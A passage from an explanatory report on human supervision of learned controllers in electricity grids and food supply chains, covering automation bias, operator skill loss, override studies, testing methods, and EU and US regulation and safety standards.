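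Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a plant can make its operators' work harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the rest, which are mostly rare and difficult. Automation also removes the easy, everyday work that operators used to practise on.

Operators lose their skill at the controls when they don't use it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After years of only watching the process, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner again, and usually has to take over when something is already wrong. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections.

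Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. In plants run by hand, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but they don't have that time when responding to an alarm.

Watching for rare faults is hard too. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Keeping a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Faults therefore have to be detected by an automatic alarm, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. At FirstEnergy in 2003, the operators didn't notice that their alarm system had failed.

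A good controller can mask a fault by compensating for it. As ice builds up on a freezer's coils, the controller runs the compressors harder and the room stays at −20 °C. Staff who watch only the temperature see nothing unusual until the compressors reach full power and the food begins to warm.

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies of attention and of process operators. She did not test learned controllers, but her argument doesn't depend on how engineers built the controller. The argument also suggests that early experience with automation may be misleading, because the first supervisors learned their skills by controlling the process manually. At the Yokkaichi chemical plant, a recruit who joined after the learned controller took over may never have adjusted the valves by hand.

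### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a wrong recommendation because it comes from an automated system. The opposite error is a needless override, in which a person rejects a correct recommendation.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) shows automation bias among pilots choosing an airport for a diverted flight. In one scenario, the AI recommended Hanover, which the airline also preferred. Heavy traffic made Hanover a poor choice, but the AI didn't take traffic into account. One of eight pilots without the AI chose Hanover without considering the traffic. In three groups of eight, each using a different version of the AI, six, four and three pilots did so. These groups are too small to rank the versions. The AI could also sway pilots without recommending anything, for instance by marking slightly wet runways in red.

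In another scenario, the AI favoured Casablanca, as did almost every pilot without AI support. A trial using only scenarios like this would have revealed no problem, so tests of supervision have to include cases where the AI gives wrong advice. Wrong advice can also be worse than none. In a simulated process-control task, people who had come to rely on a diagnostic aid were much less accurate when it gave a wrong answer than when it stopped working.

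Needless overrides matter as well, because most recommendations from a good controller are right. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those that staff catch, and f the share of right recommendations that they reject. Let c be the harm from one needless override, as a fraction of the harm from accepting one wrong recommendation. Supervision does more good than harm if

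e · d > (1 − e) · f · c

Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and staff catch 70% of them but also reject 5% of the right ones. They stop 14 errors and make 49 needless overrides. Supervision is then worthwhile only if a needless override does less than about 29% as much harm as a wrong recommendation. If a better controller makes only two errors in 1,000 and the staff's rates stay the same, that threshold falls to about 3%. Staff would probably catch a smaller share of the errors, since they would see so few.

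### Trials in grid control rooms

Few published trials have tested an AI adviser with experienced grid staff. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, tested one in a simulated control room at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A neural network recommended actions to keep the grid within its limits if a component failed. The only participant, a research engineer with control-room experience, solved each problem once with the recommendations and once without, on different days.

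The AI's recommendations made no clear difference to speed or to the number of actions. The participant's heartbeat suggested slightly more mental effort early in the trials with the AI, perhaps from checking its suggestions. The participant trusted the operating manual more than the AI and often disregarded the AI's suggestions, which departed from usual practice and identified equipment by bus number, although operators know substations by name. With only one participant, the study can't show how operators in general would behave, but it did expose faults that developers can fix.

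*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studies GridOptions, a tool in use at the Dutch grid operator TenneT. The tool proposes ways to prevent overloaded lines up to 24 hours in advance. It shows operators evidence for and against several options, to discourage them from simply accepting or rejecting one answer.

All eight senior operators who used the tool took part. They scored 90 out of 100 for completing a set of steps with it, and their trust in AI tools averaged 69. Only three operators rated their workload, and they rated it at zero. Two of the three were chosen because they had done well in the first session. These results show that the tool is easy to use. But as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, the operators did not have to detect wrong or inferior advice. The workload ratings also came from a calm test session,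 so they are weak evidence of what the workload would be on a winter evening with two lines out of service.

In *Control Room of the Future*, Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of two operators during training at the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). Each workstation had seven main screens, and operators had to piece together information from poorly connected programs with inconsistent designs. Goodwin and colleagues conclude that this raises mental load and impairs decisions. They did not test an AI adviser, but one that adds an eighth screen could make the problem worse even if its advice is good.

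Larger experiments have used simulated chemical plants. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided 92 participants into four equal groups, one of which had AI support. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compared people running a simulated formaldehyde plant with and without a box of AI suggestions, which named the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded. In one such experiment, people with AI support had smaller pupils, a sign of lower mental load, but other bodily measures did not clearly change. The 92 participants had a mean age of 25 and training in chemical engineering, and only some were familiar with control-room work. Experiments with such participants can test whether a display is clear, but not how much skill an operator loses after ten years of watching automation.

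The GridOptions study received funding from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. The project has since prepared more demanding tests. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a report on the project's progress up to September 2025, describes 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, simulated cyberattacks and failures, and procedures for measuring workload and trust. The report does not yet contain results from operators.

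### An assistant that warns of its own failure

If people can't watch a controller all day, the controller could alert them when it is likely to fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition built around this idea. Programs ran part of a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks and could raise an alarm when they had low confidence in their own actions. The ideal warning came 35 minutes before a blackout. A warning didn't count if it came more than an hour ahead, or in the last 10 minutes, when an operator would have no time to study the problem.

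The designers also had to discourage constant alarms, so they gave each program an attention budget of at most three alarms. Each alarm used one, and the budget recovered by 1.5 alarms a day.

The two best programs each kept the power on in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of eight. In most of the other failures, the warning came only 10 minutes ahead, often because a major line had just failed. The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the test. Some of the alarms that weren't followed by a failure may have been reasonable, since the program went on to solve the problem itself. But an operator who interrupted other work for every alarm would usually have found that the grid survived.

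Marot and colleagues also tried simple alarm rules on two other programs. For a program that took no action, a rule based on line outages and overloads gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 failures. For a program that simulated many possible actions and chose the best, the same rule worked in only 10 of 24. Adding a simulation of further line losses raised these figures to 21 and 13. The better program solved the obvious problems itself, so its failures had less obvious causes and were harder to predict. This resembles Bainbridge's point about controllers that hide faults.

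The competition used a formula to represent the operator's attention, and no people took part. It therefore shows how often a program can give 35 minutes' notice, but not whether an operator would save the grid in that time.

### When shop staff change automatic orders

Food retail has better evidence about overrides because shops record thousands of them. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010) analysed orders for 19,417 combinations of product and shop in five supermarkets. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. This improved on the automatic system, which ignored the work of stocking shelves and the extra sales from fuller shelves. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with similar stock levels.

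That result supports letting staff override orders and using their overrides to improve the program. But that study didn't focus on fresh food, where staff have a stronger reason to cut orders because surplus soon spoils. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines 20,787 decisions about packaged meat and ready meals in three shops of a European chain. It finds that staff were more likely to cut a proposed order if the product had sold out in the previous week.

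The proposed explanation is that managers mistake sales for demand, an error called censorship bias that ordering programs can also make. Suppose the milk shop has 30 cartons one day and sells out at three in the afternoon. The ordering program estimates that customers wanted 40 and orders accordingly. The manager sees sales of 30, thinks the order is too large and cuts it.

With other factors held constant, staff were 1.9 percentage points more likely to cut an order after a recent sell-out, from a base of 8.6%. The estimated chance that the product would then sell out was 37% after these cuts, compared with 15% after other cuts. Most of that gap is due to the product rather than the manager's mistake, because in the paper's model, products that have just sold out are more likely to sell out again whatever staff order.

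*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* also simulated blocking some cuts, using data from two more shops, where 154 of 842 cuts led to a sell-out. Blocking every cut made within a week of a sell-out would have stopped 128 cuts, of which 51 had led to another sell-out. The estimated gain in profit was about four times the added cost of stock and waste. Blocking all small cuts would have lost money, because most of them did no harm. The study did not test these rules in a shop, and staff might respond to them by cutting orders earlier or ignoring the program in other ways.

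*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer, where staff overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. Staff did better than the tool with products whose sales were still growing, but worse with mature and declining products. A likely reason is that the tool has little sales history for a new product, while staff may have heard why customers want it. Car parts don't spoil, so the size of the effect may not carry over to food.

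All three studies suggest that people should have the most freedom where they have information the program lacks. A shop manager who has heard that a school trip is coming on Thursday should be able to raise the sandwich order. When someone cuts an order after a sell-out, the program could prompt for a reason and show estimated lost sales beside recorded sales. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues suggest in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that AI systems show people patterns in their own decisions. A manager could then see how often past cuts had left the shelf empty.

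### Matching supervision to the speed of the loop

What a person can usefully do depends on how much time they have to decide. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) likewise concludes that operators need different kinds of cooperation with AI over different timeframes.

| Decisions | Time for a person | Person's role | If nobody responds |
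|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly grid schedules, daily food orders | Half an hour or more | Approves before anything changes | The last approved schedule or a simple ordering rule applies |
| Five-minute dispatch, greenhouse climate | A few minutes | Can veto an action | The action goes ahead if it passes the automatic checks |
| Grid frequency, milk pasteurisation | Seconds or less | Sets limits beforehand and reviews records later | The safety filter and fallback act alone |

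Operator approval suits work that can be done ahead of time. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that suggests changes to the grid's layout in under three seconds and leaves the operator to evaluate them and confirm one. The operator may need many minutes to judge a suggestion, especially an unfamiliar one.

Approval also fails when the supervisor has too many decisions to make. A shop manager with half an hour to approve 300 orders has six seconds for each, which is enough to notice an order for 10,000 cartons but not one that is 30% too low. The program should automatically approve routine orders within fixed limits and send the manager only the unusual ones, perhaps 15 a day, with two minutes for each.

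Giving an operator a few minutes to veto an action is a weaker safeguard. Operators needed 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for a plant, so someone new to the situation can catch only obvious mistakes in five. The lack of a veto doesn't show that anyone checked the action, because the operator may be on the telephone about another fault. Automatic checks therefore have to be strong enough to make the action safe without a veto.

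Nobody can intervene in time in a loop that acts within seconds, such as the one in the earlier frequency example. For failures this fast, Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and says the plant should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. People still supervise such a loop by setting limits on its commands, reading the records afterwards and deciding whether the controller stays in use.

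### Measuring whether supervision works

The owner can plant errors to measure how often staff catch wrong advice. In a simulator, the AI might recommend a power cut when the warmest pallet is at 4.9 °C, or propose switching off a line that the grid needs. By the earlier rule of 3 divided by the number of trials, staff would have to catch all of about 60 planted errors to show that they miss fewer than 5%. With eight operators, that is seven or eight each. The planted errors should be rare and hard to predict, because someone who expects one in every session will look harder than on an ordinary night shift. Bainbridge warns against making a live system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting it. The test should also count how many good recommendations staff reject.

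Takeover time should run from the start of the fault until the plant is stable again. Stopping the clock when the operator first touches a control leaves out the hardest part. In the warehouse's frozen section, if the cooling stops with the food at the fallback threshold of −18.375 °C, staff have 15 minutes to notice, find the cause and restart the compressors. If nine takeovers take 10 minutes and one takes 25, the food passes its limit once, even though the average is 11.5 minutes. Some drills should come without warning, at night and while staff are busy with something else.

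Manual drills show whether people can still run the plant after taking over. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), which describes the method used in the Pacific Northwest test, offers useful measures for a grid: the time to a solution, the amount of switching and other changes made, and how far equipment remains outside its limits. A greenhouse could record how much the temperature swings while a grower controls the vents by hand. The owner should take these measurements before the learned controller is installed and repeat the same drill every few months to detect any loss of skill.

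To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge recommends a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. A greenhouse or a shop can switch to manual control at little risk, but grid operators will mostly need a simulator. Trainers cannot simulate faults they have not foreseen, so they should also include faults that the operators have never seen. Drills in which staff only follow written procedures are a poor test of how they would handle a failure that has no procedure.

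## What laws, standards and regulators ask for

The owner of a learned controller is mostly free to decide how to test it, though laws limit that freedom unevenly. Europe's main AI law covers electricity but not food. Food law already regulated automatic equipment long before anyone used neural networks with it.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes "safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

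In May, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published its interpretation of this entry in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm to people or damage to property. A national government must also have named the organisation using it as critical under the EU's resilience directive. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the same program is therefore high-risk at one company and unregulated at another.

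A government can name electricity organisations including grid operators, power producers, storage companies and firms that pool flexible demand. According to European Commission guidelines on the directive (2025), an organisation qualifies only if an incident there could cause significant disruption. A single refrigerated warehouse with 300 kW of compressors would be unlikely to qualify, but a company that sells the combined reserve of five hundred such warehouses might.

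The table gives some of the draft's examples for electricity. The Commission also publishes them on its AI Act Service Desk website, under *Critical Infrastructure*.

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drones that guard a site's perimeter | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data, to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | Concerns critical functions |
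| Detection of anomalies in grid data, for an operator to check | No | Only adds to the operator's information |
| Warnings of coming outages, sent to a control room | No | One precaution among several; takes no action itself |
| Demand forecasts used to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts of grid imbalance, for instance over 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm |

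The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart. The draft states elsewhere that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list, yet the second detector seems to be left off the list partly because of the operator's check.

The reasoning about outage warnings is weaker still. The Commission argues that a wrong warning creates no outage, but this addresses only false alarms, not missed warnings like those at FirstEnergy in 2003.

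The Commission accepts that an error in an imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it still leaves these forecasts out. The draft focuses on injuries and broken equipment, so it gives little weight to a power cut in itself.

The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), from the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, while SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* mentions no formal timetable.

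### Whether an optimiser can escape

Most learned controllers on working plants exist to save energy or money. The draft excludes systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost. Two months after its publication, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, wrote a similar exclusion into law. Under the regulation, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation is not a safety component. However, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component.

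The maker's description therefore doesn't decide whether a program is a safety component. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives an example from the draft's chapter on consumer and industrial products. A program that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component, because its failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or an explosion.

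It is less clear how this test applies to a grid, because the draft's infrastructure chapter concentrates on protective purpose and was written before the amendment. For example, a learned controller might choose the cheapest generator outputs every five minutes. A bad choice could overload a line until it sags into a tree and starts a fire, which points towards high-risk status. The owner would reply that a relay disconnects the line first. Under the draft, assessors should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, which supports the owner's argument.

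If the final version keeps this approach, a learned controller behind a conventional guard may fall outside the high-risk class, but a learned guard will not. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to place the trust in a simple guard. However, the draft sets no standard for how good the backup has to be. A thermostat could be called a backup even if it shares its only probe with the learned controller or fails in one emergency out of ten. An owner who relies on a backup to avoid the Act's duties should show that it is independent and how often it works.

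A provider also can't avoid the rules just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes those uses, according to the general chapter of the European Commission's draft.

### What high-risk status requires

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. A utility that trains its own controller is both a provider and a deployer.

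Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. A person must also be able to oversee it and stop it safely, a requirement that suits a dairy better than a power grid.

The Act also requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider sets in advance. This is close to what an assurance case needs, but the Act has nothing like the failure rates in IEC 61508 to show which thresholds are appropriate to the system's purpose, as it requires them to be. Two providers of similar voltage controllers could in good faith choose thresholds that differ by a factor of a hundred.

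Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that, before sale, the provider assesses whether the system complies, declares that it does, attaches the CE mark and registers it. Among the stand-alone uses on the list, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. A provider of grid software therefore assesses its own system, and an outsider may never look for defeaters unless an authority asks for the file. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

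A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment, including retraining, do not count as substantial. This exemption could work well when the provider commits to an automatic test or proof before each update. Merely announcing monthly retraining shows very little about next month's version. A utility that retrains a purchased controller on its own data risks taking over the provider's duties, since these pass to any company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system.

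Deployers must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Providers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. These reports could eventually supply the failure data missing from most trials of learned controllers.

Companies can gain a legal presumption that they comply by following harmonised European standards, but most of those don't exist yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a note updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI. It covers how a company organises its work, but not questions such as how many simulated faults a voltage controller should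 survive, which are left to standards still in preparation.

### The delay to December 2027

The duties for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 because the standards and the national authorities were late. The start date of the new exclusion for optimisers is uncertain. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* lists it as applying only from 2 August 2028, whereas the regulation's introduction gives December 2027 for that whole part of the Act as it concerns infrastructure.

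Systems already on the market before the deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The exemption covers a type and model, not just the units already sold. If a company sells its first battery controller in November 2027, it can install the same model at a thousand more sites in 2029 without meeting the new duties, provided the design stays unchanged. Whether giving an existing network new weights changes its design is open to argument. The safer reading is that it does, at least when the controller's behaviour changes noticeably, because a retrained controller has a new decision rule. Otherwise, a provider could replace everything the controller had learned and keep the exemption.

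### Food under European law

The Act's list of infrastructure does not include food, so a learned controller in a dairy is not high-risk under that list, no matter how many people the dairy supplies.

AI in a food machine can also be classed as high-risk if the machine is a product that other EU safety laws already cover. One of those laws concerns pressure equipment, so a learned component that keeps a canning vessel from bursting could be high-risk. That classification would protect workers near the vessel, but not people who later eat from an underheated can. The Digital Omnibus moved most of the requirements for AI in machinery into machinery law, where they should apply by 2 August 2028.

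The Commission can add uses to the list and reviews it every year. Food might be a candidate, because the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the resilience directive, which includes food.

For now, AI control in food supply chains is governed mainly by hygiene law. Regulation 852/2004 requires food businesses beyond the farm to run procedures based on HACCP and to review them whenever a product, process or step changes. It also requires businesses that heat-treat food in sealed containers to check temperature, pressure and sealing regularly, including with automatic devices. This requirement applies regardless of how the device reaches its decisions. If unsafe food may have reached the market, the business must withdraw it and inform the authorities.

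EU law requires quick-frozen food to stay at −18 °C or below, with brief rises of up to 3 °C allowed in transport. Warehouses and vehicles must have instruments that record the air temperature at regular intervals, and businesses must keep the records for at least a year. An inspector can enforce these rules without understanding how an AI controller works. But air can be cold while a newly delivered pallet is still warm, so a controller could keep the recorded temperature within the limit while some of the food is too warm. The rules also don't require anyone to show beforehand what a new controller would do in a power cut.

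The European Union's *Resilience of Critical Entities Directive* (2022) addresses food shortages, which hygiene law does not cover, but it applies to only a few large companies. Governments may name only food businesses that have a significant market share and are engaged exclusively in logistics, wholesale distribution and large-scale industrial production. The word "exclusively" may leave out a supermarket chain that runs warehouses as well as shops. A named company must assess its risks, take proportionate measures and report a significant disruption within 24 hours.

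The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, generally covers medium-sized and large companies in food wholesaling and industrial food processing, along with much of the energy sector. These companies must manage security risks, plan for recovery, and send an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A European wholesaler that suffered an attack like UNFI's would have to report it.

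Neither directive sets a minimum standard for how an ordering program behaves. A supermarket could let a machine-learning program order all its fresh food without having to show any European authority a simulation first.

### Guidance and grid rules in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act for infrastructure. The most detailed official advice is voluntary guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published in December 2025 with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It addresses owners of industrial control systems in any sector, so it applies to both bottling lines and substations.

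CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. If owners choose AI, the agencies advise testing it first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside production, including hardware-in-the-loop tests, and only then in the working plant. The trial at the Yokkaichi chemical plant followed essentially the same stages.

The agencies also want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest safety thresholds and independent sensor readings that trigger human intervention. They also advise owners to set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. For control loops that act within seconds, this advice amounts to keeping AI out or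 building very good automatic protection.

The guidance is blunter about language models, which can invent plausible but false answers and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. This doesn't rule out using a language model to summarise alarms, but if an operator acts on a false summary, the model has in effect influenced a safety decision.

Some of the most useful advice concerns contracts, which should require vendors to tell owners where a product contains AI, to report signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and to let owners switch it off. Logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, so that an investigator could tell whether the AI or an operator opened a breaker.

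The guidance gives few numbers. Its worked example is a program that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The only risk it states is that staff may replace parts too early. It sets no maximum for missed failures, the errors that would leave a grid short of power.

The agencies concede that current international standards for AI mostly concern office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards infrastructure requires. In April 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published a concept note for a critical-infrastructure profile of its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, and EPRI's SAFERai.power initiative can't bind utilities either. New York has chosen to audit how its utilities use AI. An audit can reveal what is in use, which regulators need to know before they can set sensible limits.

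NERC's reliability standards are law for the companies that run the main American grid. They mostly regulate results and procedures, whatever software is involved. After losing a large generator, for example, the responsible company normally has 15 minutes to restore its balance between supply and demand. Companies must correct violations of the most serious limits on power flow by a set deadline of at most 30 minutes. These deadlines also apply when a company uses a machine-learned dispatch program.

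NERC's cybersecurity standards require companies to test changes to the most important control systems before deployment, but the test checks whether the security controls still work, not whether a retrained program makes good decisions. Control-room operators must hold a NERC certificate, but a program that advises them doesn't need one, and still wouldn't if it took over part of their job. NERC can act faster through alerts, as it did with data centres in 2026, but it can't enforce the actions the alerts recommend.

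### American rules for automatic food control

Most American food plants must have a written safety plan under the FDA's preventive-control rules. The plan identifies hazards and the controls that prevent them, such as a cooking temperature. A qualified person must validate process controls with scientific or technical evidence before the plan takes effect or, where necessary, within 90 days after production begins. The company must review the plan at least every three years, and earlier if a significant change could create a new hazard. Using a learned controller to run a cooker looks like such a change, although the rules don't mention this case.

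A company monitoring refrigerated storage may keep only exception records, which show when temperature control was lost. If the limit is 5 °C and a learned controller brings salads to 4.9 °C every afternoon, those records stay empty. Food inspectors may accept this, but anyone assessing the controller needs the full temperature history.

Milk has stricter rules, and they are the best existing template for regulating a learned controller in either sector. The FDA's model milk code, which states adopt, has a section on computers that carry out a pasteuriser's public-health functions. Such a computer must do nothing else, and no other computer may command or override it. Inspectors seal access to its program. They also seal the settings that limit the flow, so milk can't move through the holding tube too fast.

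A dairy can therefore let a learned controller adjust the hot water and the pump within those limits, but the controller can't reach the valve that sends underheated milk back. The code requires the same kind of protection that the Simplex architecture provides, and it could be written without predicting what kind of software would run the rest of the plant.

### What functional-safety standards say about learning

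Functional safety concerns equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as a shutdown system. IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels, binds a company only where a law, regulator or contract refers to it. Such references are common in process plants.

The standard's 2010 edition mentions AI only as a way to correct faults. It lists this use as not recommended at levels 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1. A company can still use AI this way at levels 2 to 4 if it justifies the choice and agrees it with the assessor. The rest of the software requirements are a larger obstacle because they assume that an engineer can trace each safety requirement to a piece of code and review it, and a neural network's weights contain nothing comparable to trace.

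ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies uses of AI by what the AI does and how well existing methods can assure it. The AI may carry out a safety function, help engineers develop one, affect how often one has to act without being part of it, or be kept separate enough to have no influence on it. The report also divides AI technology into three classes: technology that existing standards can handle, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known.

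The refrigerated warehouse shows why this sorting helps. The thermostat performs the safety function, and the learned controller is outside it. But if the controller lets the food warm too far ten times a year instead of once, the thermostat has to step in ten times as often. If the thermostat misses one event in 100, unsafe food then gets through about once in ten years instead of once in a hundred. An assessor who examines only the thermostat will miss this increase, because the thermostat itself hasn't changed.

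A technical report describes and advises, but ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn these ideas into requirements, with guidance and examples. Until companies can use such requirements, a conventional guard remains much easier to certify.

### Binding numbers or flexible guidance

Supporters of binding, quantified requirements can point to Spain, where the voltage rules before the 2025 blackout set no response time or penalty for generators. A company also bears only a small part of the cost when its controller contributes to a blackout, so it has too little reason to pay to prepare for the rarest emergencies. An inspector can also refuse to approve a system that misses a numerical requirement without having to win a technical dispute about neural networks.

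Opponents reply that nobody yet knows the right number for most uses. If a law demanded fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours from the warehouse's learned controller alone, the owner could never run the controller long enough to prove it complied, even though the thermostat already makes the warehouse safe. Companies may also aim for the number and forget its purpose. Laws are also slower to correct than voluntary guidance, which can change as soon as engineers learn something. The EU, for example, had to amend its definition of a safety component before the infrastructure duties had begun to apply.

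The difficulty of choosing the right number is a strong objection to limits on a learned component but a weak one to limits on the whole plant. Food law already sets temperatures and lets businesses decide how to meet them. Grid rules can likewise require a plant to provide 200 kW within 30 seconds, or require voltage to stay within a range for a stated share of the time, including the hours when it matters most.

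A limit on outcomes is enough where someone can hold back a bad batch of food. On a power grid, the first violation may be a blackout, so regulators also need evidence in advance. The most practical binding limit for grids is probably a maximum failure rate for the guard and fallback, which engineers can test thousands of times on a rig. Non-binding guidance can then cover the learned controller, where methods are still changing quickly.

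The table compares what the main instruments ask for. Proof barely appears.

| Instrument | Proof | Runtime protection | Validated simulation | Field trial | Incident reporting | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Robustness required; backups are one option | Testing required, method left open | Allowed | Required | Required |
| EU resilience and cybersecurity directives | No | Continuity and recovery measures | No | No | Required, first notice within 24 hours | No specific rule for AI |
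| EU food hygiene law | No | Monitoring and correction at critical points | No | Checks that procedures work | Required for unsafe food on the market | Trained staff |
| CISA and partners' guidance | No | Recommended | Recommended, including hardware in the loop | Recommended after other tests | Voluntary | Recommended |
| NERC standards | No | Required for grid protection | Model checks required | Tests or recorded events for generator models | Required | Certified operators |
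| US preventive-control rules | No | Monitoring and correction | No | Evidence that process controls work | Under separate food law | Qualified person |
| FDA model milk code | No | Required, on a dedicated computer | No | Inspectors test the equipment | No specific rule for AI | Operator checks and records |
| IEC 61508 | Recommended at higher levels | Main subject | Recommended | Validation after installation | Internal records and analysis | Depends on the safety function |
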